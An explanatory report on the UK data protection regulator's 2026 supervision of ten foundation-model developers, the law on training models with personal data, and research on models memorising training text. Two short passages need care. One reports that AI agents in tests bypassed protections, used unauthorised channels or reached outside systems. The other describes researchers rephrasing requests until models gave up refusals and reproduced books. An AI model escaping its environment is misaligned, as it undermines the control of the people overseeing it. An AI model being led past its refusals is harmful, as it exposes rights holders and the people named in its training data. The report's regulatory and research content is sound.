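# The UK data protection regulator's supervision of AI developers and the commitments it secured in 2026

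## The UK data protection regulator, the law it applies and its powers

On 8 October 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reported that ten large developers of foundation models had changed, or had promised to change, how they handle personal data. The ICO secured these changes and promises through supervision, using questions, meetings and requests, without issuing fines or enforcement notices. It had also chosen an eleventh company, Elon Musk's xAI, for supervision, but paused that work after opening a formal investigation into xAI's chatbot Grok, according to Stan (2026) in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*.

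A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on very broad data and that can serve many purposes. The same model may power a chatbot, a search box and a company's customer-service tool. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) lists the ten developers as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Most organisations that use AI are deployers, which means they use a model or product from a company like these in their own business rather than building a foundation model themselves. A change in one developer's practice therefore affects its deployers and their customers, as well as people who have never used a chatbot but whose words the developer copied from the web.

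### The ICO and the Information Commission

The regulator began in 1984 as the Data Protection Registrar. It became the Data Protection Commissioner in 2000 and the ICO in 2001, according to the ICO's *A year in review*. AI is only one part of its work. It oversees how businesses and public bodies across the economy use personal data, and it also enforces freedom of information law and the rules on marketing calls, texts and cookies. *The ICO at a turning point*, by Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues, cites the regulator's last annual report as showing that the public sent it 76,743 data protection complaints in 2025/26, almost double the number of the year before.

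Until September 2026 the ICO was a "corporation sole", meaning that all its statutory powers belonged to one office-holder, the Information Commissioner. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this arrangement with a board. On 30 September 2026 the ICO's functions passed to the Information Commission, whose executive and non-executive members are collectively responsible for its decisions. The regulator's role, responsibilities and powers did not change, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's announcement, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). References to the Information Commissioner elsewhere in UK law now mean the Commission.

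The October announcement therefore came from a body eight days old, and writers used different names for it. Stan kept the old name. Jameson used the new one in *Mind the gap*, a lawyer's analysis of 14 October, and DIGIT combined the two as "Information Commission's Office". The functions and powers carried over intact, so "ICO" can refer to either body.

John Edwards, the last Information Commissioner, had left by then. In February 2026 the ICO commissioned an independent investigation into his conduct. *ICO strips commissioner Edwards of responsibilities in HR inquiry* (Scroxton, 2026) reported on 10 June that he had temporarily lost his responsibilities. He resigned on 19 June, after the investigation found a case to answer. He accepted that he had at times shown poor judgement and made jokes that caused offence, according to Civil Service World's *John Edwards resigns as information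 commissioner after investigation finds 'case to answer'* (2026). Paul Arnold, his deputy and the ICO's chief executive, took over the Commissioner's duties.

In October 2026 Arnold led the new Commission as interim chief executive, with seven newly appointed non-executive members and no permanent chair. The regulator also had a new sponsoring department, DCMS, because the incoming Burnham government had abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology over the summer. On 26 November the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, launched a review of the regulator's culture, accountability and governance, led by the barrister Karon Monaghan KC, which should report in the first quarter of 2027 (DCMS, *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched*, 2026). These changes don't affect the regulator's legal powers, but the people who eventually judge whether the developers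 kept their promises may not be the people who obtained them.

### Why training a model falls under data protection law

The UK's main data protection law is the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that the country kept after Brexit. It applies alongside the Data Protection Act 2018. Neither law mentions foundation models, but the UK GDPR applies whenever an organisation processes personal data, whatever the technology. "Processing" covers nearly anything one can do with data, including collecting, copying, storing, sorting and deleting it.

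An AI developer typically gathers much of its training material by web scraping, which means running software that copies pages in bulk. The pages contain names, opinions, photographs, CVs and family news, so the developer is processing personal data before training begins. It processes personal data again when it cleans the text and trains the model on it, and again if it fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller dataset) with material such as users' conversations. According to the ICO's *Regulating AI* (2024), the law covers every stage of a model's life and every company in the supply chain that handles personal data.

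Developers have contested parts of this, and the ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) records their arguments and its replies. The ICO's general position was that data protection law has no "AI exemption". Many developers said that they never meant to process personal data and that it was included incidentally. The ICO answered that intention makes no difference. Others focused on "personally identifiable information", a term that usually suggests names, phone numbers and the like, but the legal concept of personal data is broader. Both replies follow fairly directly from the wording of the law. Some developers also argued that a finished model does not "store" anybody's data. The ICO had said since 2020 that models can contain personal data, but it conceded that when and how this happens needed more research. Developers had most room to argue on this point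 because it depends on technical facts about models.

To illustrate the main concepts, suppose a woman writes on a public parenting forum, under her own name, that her son has epilepsy, and a developer's software copies the post into a training set.

*Personal data* is information that relates to a living person who can be identified, either directly or by combining details. The woman's name is personal data, and so is the remark about her son if a reader could work out who he is. The *controller* decides why and how to use the data. Here the controller is the developer, because it chose to copy the forum and decided what to do with the copy. A *processor* handles data on a controller's instructions, as a cloud company does when it only stores the training set.

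The ICO determines whether a company is a controller or a processor by looking at who actually makes the decisions about the data, whatever the contract says. One company can be a controller for one activity and a processor for another. The ICO treats a developer that uses a business customer's data for its own purposes as a controller for that use. It rejected a suggestion from some respondents to its consultation that a developer using such data to improve its own model is only a processor, because the customer benefits from the improvement. Two companies can also be joint controllers, in which case they must agree which of them is responsible for what.

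A controller needs a *lawful basis*, one of a fixed list of legal grounds, before it uses personal data. An online shop that gives a buyer's address to a courier can rely on its contract with the buyer. The developer has no contract with the woman on the forum and never asked for her consent. In 2024 the list had six entries, and the ICO thought that five of them (consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests and public task) were unlikely to fit scraping web pages for training, which left legitimate interests.

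*Legitimate interests* allows an organisation to use data without consent if it passes three tests. It must have a genuine purpose. It must need the data for that purpose, meaning that no reasonable and less intrusive method would work. And the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its own interest. A shop that keeps CCTV recordings for a few weeks to catch thieves will normally pass. The written record of these tests is called a legitimate interests assessment.

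The third test, the balance, is difficult for developers because scraping is what the ICO calls invisible processing. The woman does not know that anyone copied her post, so she cannot object or ask the developer to delete it. The changes that the ten developers made or promised mostly relate to this problem. DIGIT summarises them as clearer information, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards.

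*Special category data* is data on sensitive matters listed in law, including health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual life. The son's epilepsy is an example. To process such data, a controller needs both a lawful basis and one of the conditions in Article 9 of the UK GDPR. One condition covers data that people have plainly made public about themselves, but here the mother published the diagnosis, not the boy. A scraper that copies millions of pages can hardly avoid collecting posts like hers. Jameson observes that no condition in the matching article of the EU's GDPR fits model development neatly or generally.

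### The regulator's powers, from mildest to strongest

*Regulating AI* describes most of the ways the ICO can respond to a problem of this kind. The power to issue a reprimand comes from Article 58 of the UK GDPR.

| Tool | What the ICO does with it |
|---|---|
| Advice | Publishes guidance, answers questions from innovators, works with companies on new products in its "regulatory sandbox" and audits those that agree to it |
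| Supervision | Questions and meets selected companies over a long period and asks for changes, without a formal finding that anyone broke the law |
| Information notice | Requires an organisation to hand over information |
| Assessment notice | Requires access to premises, so that staff can examine equipment and see how the organisation handles data |
| Reprimand | States formally that an organisation broke the law, with no order or fine attached |
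| Enforcement notice | Orders an organisation to stop processing, delete data or take other steps |
| Fine | Imposes a penalty of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

Advice and supervision depend on cooperation. Organisations must respond to information and assessment notices and can be fined simply for ignoring one, though receiving a notice does not mean the ICO has found a breach. A reprimand is the first of these measures in which the ICO formally states that an organisation broke the law. An enforcement notice can affect a business more seriously than its place in the table suggests. In February 2024 the ICO announced that it had ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scanning to check its employees' attendance. A similar order against a developer could in principle cover the data behind a commercial product.

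The commitments of October 2026 belong to the second row and are not orders. The ICO cannot fine a developer just for breaking a commitment. It would have to use its formal powers and show that the developer breached data protection law.

The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above £437.5 million. A lower maximum of £8.7 million or 2% applies to breaches of some duties, such as record-keeping. For companies the size of Google or Microsoft, the higher maximum is billions of pounds. Actual fines have been far smaller. According to Bishop and colleagues, the ICO issued eight fines under the UK GDPR in 2025/26, totalling £32.4 million, and two enforcement notices. The largest fines they mention were £14.47 million against Reddit, for failures over children's data, and £14 million against the outsourcing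 company Capita, after a cyber-attack. None of the fines they single out was against a developer of foundation models.

### What the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added

The Act became law in June 2025 and took effect in stages. Most of the remaining data protection provisions came into force on 5 February 2026, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). A duty on organisations to run a data protection complaints procedure followed on 19 June, and the new board followed on 30 September.

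The ICO's *One year on* (2026) describes two new powers that are useful for investigating AI developers. The regulator can now compel a witness to attend an interview, whereas under the 2018 Act it could interview an organisation's staff only if they were willing. It can also require a report from an "approved person", in effect an outside expert. Both powers may matter more for AI than for an ordinary data breach. A training set can run to trillions of words, and the decisions about what went into it may be known only to a few engineers, so a demand for documents could easily fail to uncover them. In June 2026 the ICO said that it aimed to publish guidance before using the new powers, but that it would use them where necessary in the most serious cases. The guidance was then still a draft.

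The same Act raised the maximum fine under the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover. This mostly does not give the regulator new power over AI companies, because those regulations cover marketing calls and messages, cookies and similar matters. Model training falls under the UK GDPR, where the 4% ceiling already applied.

The Act also added a seventh lawful basis, "recognised legitimate interests", which covers a short list of public-interest purposes such as preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. Training a commercial model is not on the list, so developers still have to pass the three-part test.

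### From consultation to supervision, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023, the ICO published questions that developers and deployers of generative AI (systems that produce new text, images, audio or video) needed to ask. That October, it sent the social media company Snap a preliminary enforcement notice over its My AI chatbot. The notice focused on risks to children, and its findings were provisional.

The ICO opened a five-part consultation in January 2024. It covered the lawful basis for web scraping, purpose limitation (the rule that data collected for one purpose should not be reused for another), the accuracy of training data and outputs, people's rights over their data, and the allocation of controller and processor roles. The ICO received responses from 192 organisations and 22 members of the public. In April 2024, while the consultation was under way, it set out its general approach in *Regulating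 AI*. It told ministers that the risks of AI did not call for extensive new legislation, and asked for properly resourced regulators with the power to hold organisations to account.

The ICO published its response to the consultation on 10 December 2024. It kept its positions on purpose limitation, accuracy and controllership, and revised those on web scraping and people's rights. It had at first thought that most generative AI training probably needed scraped data. Publishers and others had since told it that developers could license data instead, so it now expected developers to show why such alternatives would not be suitable. Developers had also given it no "clear and verifiable evidence" of practical measures that would let people exercise their rights, and it was increasingly concerned that many organisations had none. It said it would act if companies ignored its expectations.

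*Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* (Almond and Hayter, March 2025) set out a joint view from the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority on how the laws they enforce apply to these models. On 5 June 2025 the ICO launched a strategy for AI and for biometric technologies, which recognise people by their faces, fingerprints or other bodily traits. It said in *People must trust their information is protected in the age of AI* (2025) that it was "stepping up our supervision" of both. The ICO planned to seek assurances from foundation model developers about how they safeguard personal information, set clear expectations where compliance needed strengthening, and take action if a model caused or threatened harm, according to Inside Privacy's *The ICO's AI and biometrics strategy*. The supervision programme began the same year, and by March 2026 the regulator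 was engaging with 11 developers, according to the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026).

On 28 January 2026 the technology and business secretaries, chiefly concerned with economic growth, wrote to 19 regulators asking them to show how they would support AI (Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*). The ICO had until the end of May to publish a plan, and it replied on 29 May (ICO, 2026). For the year ahead it promised work on a code of practice for AI, guidance on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with limited human oversight) and support for consumers as AI services become more personalised, with details to follow in a new AI strategy. Edwards resigned three weeks later. On 8 October the ICO published the results of the supervision programme and a six-week call for evidence on AI agents.

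## The supervision programme and what ten developers agreed to change

The ICO ended its 2024 work on generative AI by criticising the whole industry for "a serious lack of transparency", especially about training data. Stephen Almond, then its executive director of regulatory risk, made the criticism in *Generative AI developers: it's time to tell people how you're using their information* (Almond, 2024), posted the day the ICO published its response to the consultation. This did not oblige any particular company to respond, and in 2025 the ICO set up a programme to question companies individually.

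The ICO's *Our plan of action* for 2025/26 gives the aims in more detail than the strategy's launch announcement. The regulator wanted assurances that developers had controls to prevent the misuse or reproduction of sensitive information, including child sexual abuse material. A model can sometimes repeat parts of its training data almost exactly, so a detail that somebody posted years ago may appear in an answer to a stranger. The ICO also said it might need to set clearer expectations for special category data.

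### How the programme worked

The ICO chose eleven companies based on the risk that they would break the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data, Stan reports. Stan does not explain how the ICO weighed these criteria, how it measured market share or what it counted as higher-risk data, though this probably includes the sensitive material mentioned in the plan.

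Being on the list did not imply wrongdoing, since Google or Microsoft could have qualified on market share alone. Stability AI, a much smaller London company known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, probably qualified on some other ground. The list left out some well-known developers, such as the French company Mistral and China's Alibaba. Because the ICO selected developers for size and risk, its results are a poor guide to the practices of those it did not select.

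In March 2026 the ICO reported that it was gathering evidence on how the eleven companies approached compliance and asking what they were doing to reduce harm. It was also drafting policy positions that built on the 2024 consultation. It had commissioned research into the types, scale and severity of harm that can arise at each stage of a foundation model's life, and was using this research to support its work with the developers.

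It is less clear how much the ICO used compulsory powers. In its March update, it described its separate work with employers and recruiters as voluntary, but it did not describe its dealings with AI developers that way. It could have combined informal questions with compulsory information notices. The press accounts of the October announcement mention no such notices.

Every company except xAI, whose supervision was on hold, changed something or promised to. That result depends on what the ICO accepted as a change. As far as the accounts show, rewriting one paragraph of a privacy notice would count the same as building a new tool for deleting personal data.

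Stan writes that the ICO secured the changes after "two years of scrutiny", but also dates the programme to 2025. If the programme began with the strategy of 5 June 2025, it had run for 16 months by the announcement, and even a start on 1 January 2025 would make it only 21 months. The two years may therefore include some of the ICO's earlier work. The announcement came 22 months after the ICO's December 2024 response to its consultation on generative AI, and almost 33 months after that consultation opened. The December date fits best, though Stan does not say what the two years cover.

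The ICO had reported some results before October. *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), published on 22 January, attributed changes in the generative AI products of Microsoft, LinkedIn (which Microsoft owns) and Meta to the ICO's engagement. The changes improved transparency and security, and stopped some data processing until the organisations could meet their legal obligations. Stopping processing is a more substantial change than explaining it better, so supervision can evidently affect what happens to the data itself.

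The January page also gave 18 million as the number of people who would benefit, which was an estimate of how many people in the UK use AI. This is a weak measure of the effect, because many of those people may not use the products concerned, and it omits people who do not use AI but whose data a developer trained on. Microsoft and Meta are also among the ten companies in the October announcement, and the press accounts do not make clear whether the ICO counted some of their January changes twice.

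### The ten developers

The ICO set out the results in a report called *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development*. The most specific press account is *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*, published by Privacy Laws & Business on 13 October. It describes the changes at Anthropic and Apple, and names the other eight companies without saying what each of them did.

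| Developer | Known for | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova models, Alexa assistant | Made or promised; no detail |
| Anthropic | Claude | **Made:** updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain its separate purposes for using personal data during model development |
| Apple | Apple Intelligence features on its devices | **Promised:** will add its purposes for processing training data, its safety measures and its exclusion filters to its privacy documentation and legitimate interests assessment |
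| Cohere | Models for business customers | Made or promised; no detail |
| DeepSeek | Chinese models that anyone can download | Made or promised; no detail |
| Google | Gemini | Made or promised; no detail |
| Meta | Llama models, Meta AI assistant | Made or promised; no detail (the ICO also reported product changes in January 2026) |
| Microsoft | Copilot | Made or promised; no detail (the ICO also reported product changes in January 2026) |
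| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Made or promised; no detail |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion | Made or promised; no detail |

The wording "made or promised" is deliberately vague because Privacy Laws & Business and DIGIT do not show which of the eight companies had acted by 8 October and which had only promised to. Privacy Laws & Business lists the eight as companies that "have made changes", but its opening sentence says that the ten "have made, or committed to make" changes, and DIGIT uses the same wording. Privacy Laws & Business also presents Anthropic and Apple as examples of the ICO's work, so a lack of detail about the others does not mean that they did less.

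Anthropic's non-user policy covers people who have no account with the company but whose data it may hold, for instance because its software copied a web page that mentions them. The policy now explains the distinct purposes for which Anthropic processes personal data at different stages of developing a model. A developer might use the same text to train a model, to test it and to build a filter that catches harmful requests. If these uses are different enough, the law treats them as separate purposes, and each needs its own justification. A person who wants to object also has a better chance of succeeding if they know which use they are objecting to.

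People who already suspect that Anthropic has their data can now learn more about what the company does with it, if they find the policy. Those who have never heard of Anthropic have no reason to look for it, and the ICO had them in mind when it called web scraping "invisible processing".

Apple has said that it will add details to its privacy documentation, which tells people how it uses their data, and to its legitimate interests assessment, an internal record that the law does not require a company to publish. The details are to cover why Apple processes training data, what safety measures it takes and what exclusion filters it uses.

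An exclusion filter is software that removes certain material, commonly things like payment card numbers, before training. Privacy Laws & Business does not say what Apple's filters remove. Filters matter to the balancing test because they reduce the effect of training on the people in the data. If an assessment leaves them out, the regulator has little reason to accept that the developer struck a fair balance.

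But describing a filter does not improve it, and Apple could keep its promise in full without changing how it trains its models. The ICO would gain a written account that it could compare with Apple's actual practice. The public would gain less, because it would see only what Apple put in its public documentation.

Both of the detailed examples are about what a company writes down, and neither removes anyone's data from a training set. Better documents directly address Almond's complaint in 2024, which was about transparency, but they do less for the programme's other aims. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, told the press that the commitments would help people "better understand and control" how companies use their data. Anthropic's new policy helps with understanding. The best evidence of greater control would be the stronger mechanisms for exercising data rights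 that DIGIT includes in its summary, but no press account attributes one of these to a named developer or explains how it works.

It is also unclear whether the commitments address the ICO's concern about models reproducing sensitive material. DIGIT mentions "tougher assessments of safeguards", which could well include tests of whether a model repeats personal data from its training set, but could also mean only that developers fill in longer forms. The difference would be large for the people whose data is in the training set.

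### Legal status and monitoring

The ten developers committed to making particular changes, such as Apple's additions to its documents. The headline of *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* (Burt, 2026) could mislead readers, because in full it presents the companies as promising to obey data protection law, which already bound all ten.

The developers' promises are informal. Under competition law, the Competition and Markets Authority can formally accept commitments from a company it is investigating, and a court can then enforce them. The Data Protection Act 2018 has no equivalent procedure, so the ICO cannot penalise a company just for breaking a commitment.

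A commitment can still affect a developer's legal position indirectly. Once a company publishes a more specific privacy policy, its practices have to match it, because a policy that misdescribes what the company does with personal data could breach the duty to be transparent. A fuller legitimate interests assessment gives the ICO more to examine, and the ICO can demand a copy with an information notice. When the ICO decides whether to fine an organisation, it must also consider whether a failure was intentional or negligent and how far the organisation cooperated. A developer that promised to fix a problem and then ignored it would find it hard to claim that it hadn't known about the problem.

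A developer could keep all its commitments and still be breaking the law in some other respect, perhaps one that the ICO already knows about. None of the accounts reports that the ICO found the ten companies compliant. The regulator acknowledged that current training practices present "technical challenges" for complying with UK data protection law, including data protection by design, the duty to build safeguards into a system from the start. It is raising these problems with the government.

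The ICO's expectations may also rise. It told developers that it expects privacy-enhancing technologies and technical safeguards to keep improving, which could allow stronger privacy without making AI systems less useful. A filter that seems adequate in 2026 might therefore be considered inadequate a few years later, when better ones are available.

DIGIT and Stan both report that the ICO is monitoring whether the companies deliver. Their accounts, and that of Privacy Laws & Business, leave out most of what an outsider would need in order to do the same:

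- the full text of each commitment
- a deadline for any of them, including Apple's
- how the ICO checks progress, and whether it relies on the companies' own reports
- whether it will publish the results for each company
- what it will do if a company falls behind

The method of checking matters more for some promises than for others. Anyone can compare Anthropic's privacy policy with an older copy. Testing whether a filter removes what a developer claims requires access to the data or software, or at least detailed technical records. If the ICO relied on a letter from the company, it would learn that the filter exists but not how often it fails.

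Alongside the commitments, the ICO published expectations for all developers of generative AI. Jameson lists the five topics they cover as transparency, lawful basis, people's rights, personal data in models and special category data. Developers that the ICO did not select for the programme have made no commitments, but they can hardly claim not to know what the regulator wants.

### AI agents and the call for evidence

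In its October announcement, the ICO also extended its scrutiny to AI agents. It had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, about recent tests and deployments of agents. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels or reached external systems, such as those of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

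An enquiry is a milder step than a formal investigation, and neither DIGIT nor Stan reports that the ICO accused any of the four organisations of breaking the law. One of the four, the AI Security Institute, does not sell a chatbot or any other AI product, but data protection law applies to public bodies as well as companies, and to tests as well as finished products. If an agent leaves its test environment and enters a real system, it may come across real people's data there.

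Nevinson said that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance". The law places duties on controllers and processors, which are people or organisations, and an agent is software, so a company that uses an agent can't avoid its duties because nobody told the agent to open a particular file. Deciding which company is responsible may still be difficult when one builds the model, another turns it into an agent and a third uses it.

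On the same day, the ICO opened its call for evidence, asking developers, deployers and other experts how organisations were managing the data protection risks of agents. It accepted responses until 20 November 2026. The call was separate from the supervision programme. The ICO had listed agents under emerging risks in its 2025 plan, which set out a report followed by a consultation. It published the report in January 2026.

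The ICO announced the ten companies' commitments on the same day that it opened a call for evidence about agents, so the call cannot have prompted them. The summary of *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) wrongly presents the commitments as following the call. The mistake matters because a call for evidence is an open invitation that companies are free to ignore, whereas the ten developers made their commitments after the ICO had selected them and questioned them about their compliance.

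In October the ICO added the growing personalisation of consumer AI services to its priorities. These services include general-purpose chatbots and those used for role-play or companionship. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can give more relevant answers, but it also builds up a record of what its user has confided in it. The ICO is researching the subject with the public.

The evidence on agents will feed into ICO guidance and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. The ICO's duty to produce the code depends on secondary legislation, which the government was still developing in March 2026. On 13 November, a week before the call closed, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on language models and agents in online advertising, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decision-making as forthcoming. By early December, there was no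 sign of a published outcome from the call.

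## What the regulator expects when personal data is used to train a model

The ICO's October expectations cover five topics: lawful basis, people's rights, transparency, personal data in models and special category data. Only the first two had their own chapters in the 2024 consultation, going by the law firm Cooley's list of its subjects.

According to Poireault's summary of the October position, a developer that trains a model on personal data must identify a lawful basis, provide meaningful transparency, enable people to exercise their rights, and show that its safeguards "materially reduce risk". None of these is a new legal duty, and the UK GDPR already made controllers responsible for proving that they comply. Published accounts of the October report give little of the ICO's reasoning, so the December 2024 response is still the fullest explanation for most topics. The ICO said then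 that the response did not cover all of the ICO's expectations, and that it would update its main AI guidance to match.

Developers that also operate in the EU have a second set of expectations to meet. On 7 July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* for public consultation. The draft covers private organisations that scrape the web themselves, pay someone else to do it, or reuse a dataset that another organisation scraped. The guidelines do not bind the ICO, but both regulators interpret laws with largely the same wording. Jameson finds that the two regulators broadly agree but differ in practical detail, the documents they expect and their treatment of special category data.

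A hypothetical example can illustrate all five topics. Ruth wrote on a public parenting forum, under her own name, that her son has epilepsy. A developer's software copied her post in March, and training began in June.

### Transparency

When an organisation gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned, Article 14 of the UK GDPR requires it to inform that person, normally within a month. An AI developer should tell the person who it is, what kind of data it has, where the data came from, why it wants the data and on which lawful basis, who will receive the data, how long it will keep the data and what rights the person has. It owes children the same information, though a young child's would in practice go to the parents.

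The developer knows Ruth's name but probably has no address for her. To write to her, it would have to collect more data about her, and then do the same for millions of other people. The law therefore makes an exception where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A developer that relies on it must protect people in other ways, including by making the information public. The EDPB accepts that the exception may cover scraping, depending on how the developer has designed the processing.

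A developer can therefore have a lighter duty to inform people even though it has affected more of them. One that scraped a billion pages would probably only need to publish a notice, while one that scraped fifty blogs by named patients would have to write to all fifty, because it could easily do so.

Developers therefore have to inform people mainly through public notices, which the ICO found inadequate in 2024. Developers' mechanisms and safeguards were often theoretical, and they were not meeting the requirements of Article 14, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series*. The ICO wanted accessible and specific information about what personal data developers had collected. It had already warned during the consultation that a phrase like "publicly accessible information" would not help people work out whether a training set included their data. The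 October demand for "meaningful" transparency reflects the same concern. Anthropic's and Apple's changes mostly concern the purposes of processing, so they meet only part of that demand.

For Ruth, a useful notice would say that the developer copied public forums in March, name the largest ones, explain whether it removed names, and give her a way to object. Developers may resist naming websites, because competitors could learn from the list how they built the model and publishers could learn whom to sue. But the EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content that lists the most heavily scraped web domains, so a developer that sells in both markets can hardly argue that such a list is impractical.

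If the notice appears in July, Ruth learns about the copying after training has begun, when an objection is much harder to act on. To satisfy the ICO, a developer would need a dated notice and a record of why it decided that contacting people individually was disproportionate.

### Lawful basis

Both regulators treat legitimate interests as the lawful basis that commercial developers will normally use for scraping. The EDPB sets out the same three tests as the ICO and stresses that a developer must pass all three to rely on this basis.

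*Purpose.* The developer wants to train a general language model and sell access to it. Making money is a legitimate interest, and developers rarely fail this test. In its consultation, the ICO still asked developers to describe their purpose specifically. It also treats developing a model and building an application on it as different purposes. If the developer later reused Ruth's post to build a health adviser for parents, it would need to justify that separately.

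In December 2024, the ICO changed its position on necessity more than on any other test. It began to ask why developers could not use licensed data instead. The EDPB's draft suggests technical measures for applying the same principle. Before collecting data, a developer could consider synthetic data (artificial text produced for training), set precise criteria for what it collects, and exclude websites that object to scraping. After collection, it could filter the text or replace names with placeholders.

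A developer can fairly argue that it needs text like Ruth's, because parents' conversations contain informal language and practical knowledge that encyclopaedias lack. Using her name is much harder to justify, because a model would learn almost as much about how parents talk about epilepsy if a placeholder replaced it.

Removing the name is difficult. The EDPB recommends "syntax-based" filters, which recognise data by its form. These work well for email addresses and card numbers, which follow regular patterns, but not for a sentence like "my son has epilepsy". To find that sentence, the developer would need software that can recognise health information by its meaning, and running that software over the whole collection would itself involve processing health data.

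Licensing would not settle the matter either. A contract with the forum's owner would cover copyright and give the developer permission to copy, but Ruth would still have no say. The forum probably has her email address, though, so it could at least tell her about the deal.

*Balance.* Ruth wrote for other parents, perhaps years before anyone trained commercial chatbots on such posts, so she might reasonably not have expected this use. Her post is about health and about a child, and the UK GDPR singles out children's interests for particular attention. In the developer's favour, the model may be useful to millions of people, and her post has very little influence on it. A&O Shearman says the ICO also wants developers to consider the financial impact on individuals, which would matter more to an illustrator whose work a model can imitate than to Ruth.

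Safeguards can help a developer pass the balancing test. The EDPB suggests measures such as excluding certain sources by default, collecting only freely accessible pages, making it easier for people to use their rights, and deleting or anonymising personal data as soon as possible. In December 2024 the ICO said that a developer would struggle to pass the test if people could not use their rights because they did not know about the processing. A poor notice can therefore leave a developer without a lawful basis, as well as breaching Article 14.

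My guess would be a weak basis for law, but the direction is fairly clear.

A developer could plausibly pass if it removes names, leaves out health forums, publishes its sources and acts on objections before training, but probably not if it does none of these things.

A developer cannot run the three tests separately for every post, so in practice it has to run them for each kind of source. An assessment that grouped news sites, company pages and parenting forums together as "web data" would be hard to defend. Besides the legitimate interests assessment, a developer will normally need a data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the law requires before high-risk processing. The developer should complete both before it starts scraping. To show that a safeguard materially reduces risk, it would also need measurements, such as the share of names that its filter misses in a test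 sample.

### People's rights

A person can object to any processing that rests on legitimate interests. The developer must then stop using that person's data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. If the objection succeeds, the person can have the data erased. They can also demand erasure if the developer processed the data unlawfully. The developer usually has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex.

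If Ruth objects in May, before training, the developer can search its collection for her name or the page's address, delete the post and train without it. To do this, it only needs to have kept the collection searchable and recorded where each page came from.

If she objects in September, the developer can still delete the post from the collection, which keeps it out of the next model. The current model is the difficulty. Training has adjusted billions of numbers, called weights, and no particular group of them corresponds to Ruth's post. The developer has three main options, none of them good:

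- It can retrain the model without the post, which removes its influence but may cost many millions of pounds.
- It can try "machine unlearning", which adjusts the finished weights to weaken the effect of particular data. Proving that nothing remains is difficult.
- It can filter the outputs, so that the chatbot does not repeat what Ruth wrote. The weights stay the same.

Filtering is the cheapest option, but the developer must keep Ruth's name on a list in order to suppress it. A crude filter would also block answers about other people who share her name, and it might miss a paraphrase of her story.

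These difficulties divided respondents to the 2024 consultation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *ICO Consultation on Generative AI and Data Protection*. Developers argued that it is hard to respect people's rights once a model has absorbed their data. Creative industries said that developers often disregarded those rights. Civil society groups argued that non-compliant models are unlawful and that developers should retrain them on compliant data. The ICO did not order anyone to retrain a model, but it also did not accept that difficulty excused developers from respecting people's rights. Its view changed little during the consultation, A&O Shearman reports, and in October 2026 it again told developers to enable people to exercise their rights.

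Some requests fail at an earlier stage because the developer cannot tell which data belongs to the person asking. The UK GDPR relieves a controller of some duties in that situation, but the person can supply more information to make identification possible. Ruth could do this by sending a link to her post, but her son, as an adult, might not know that the post exists.

In its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, published in December 2024, the EDPB suggested that developers leave a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it, and offer people an opt-out from the beginning. This is most useful when the notice is good enough for people to object before training starts. A developer could then show the ICO how many objections it received, how quickly it answered them, and whether it removed the objectors' data before training.

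### Whether a model contains personal data

If a finished model contains personal data, storing the model, copying it and giving it to customers count as processing. An erasure request could apply to the model itself, and companies that host a copy may have their own duties. If the model contains no personal data, the developer's duties concern only the training dataset and what users type in or receive.

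During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and software adjusts the model's weights to make the correct prediction more likely. This usually leaves general patterns in the weights rather than stored copies of web pages. Sometimes, though, the weights change so much in favour of one passage that the model can reproduce it word for word, which researchers call *memorisation*. Getting the model to output such a passage is called *extraction*. Memorisation is more likely in larger models and for text that recurs in the training data, and extraction is easier when the prompt includes more of the original passage.

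Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that a language model can reproduce personal data from its training set. They generated 600,000 samples with OpenAI's GPT-2, selected 1,800 that looked suspicious, and confirmed that 604 matched the training data verbatim. Some included people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some had appeared in only one training document.

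More recent research has extracted much longer passages from commercial models. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, all released in the first half of 2025. They gave each model the beginning of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more if it did. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers tried many slight variations of the request until one worked. For the first Harry Potter novel, Claude reproduced 95.8% of the book nearly word for word, Gemini 76.8%, Grok 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. The settings differed between models, so the figures are not a fair ranking.

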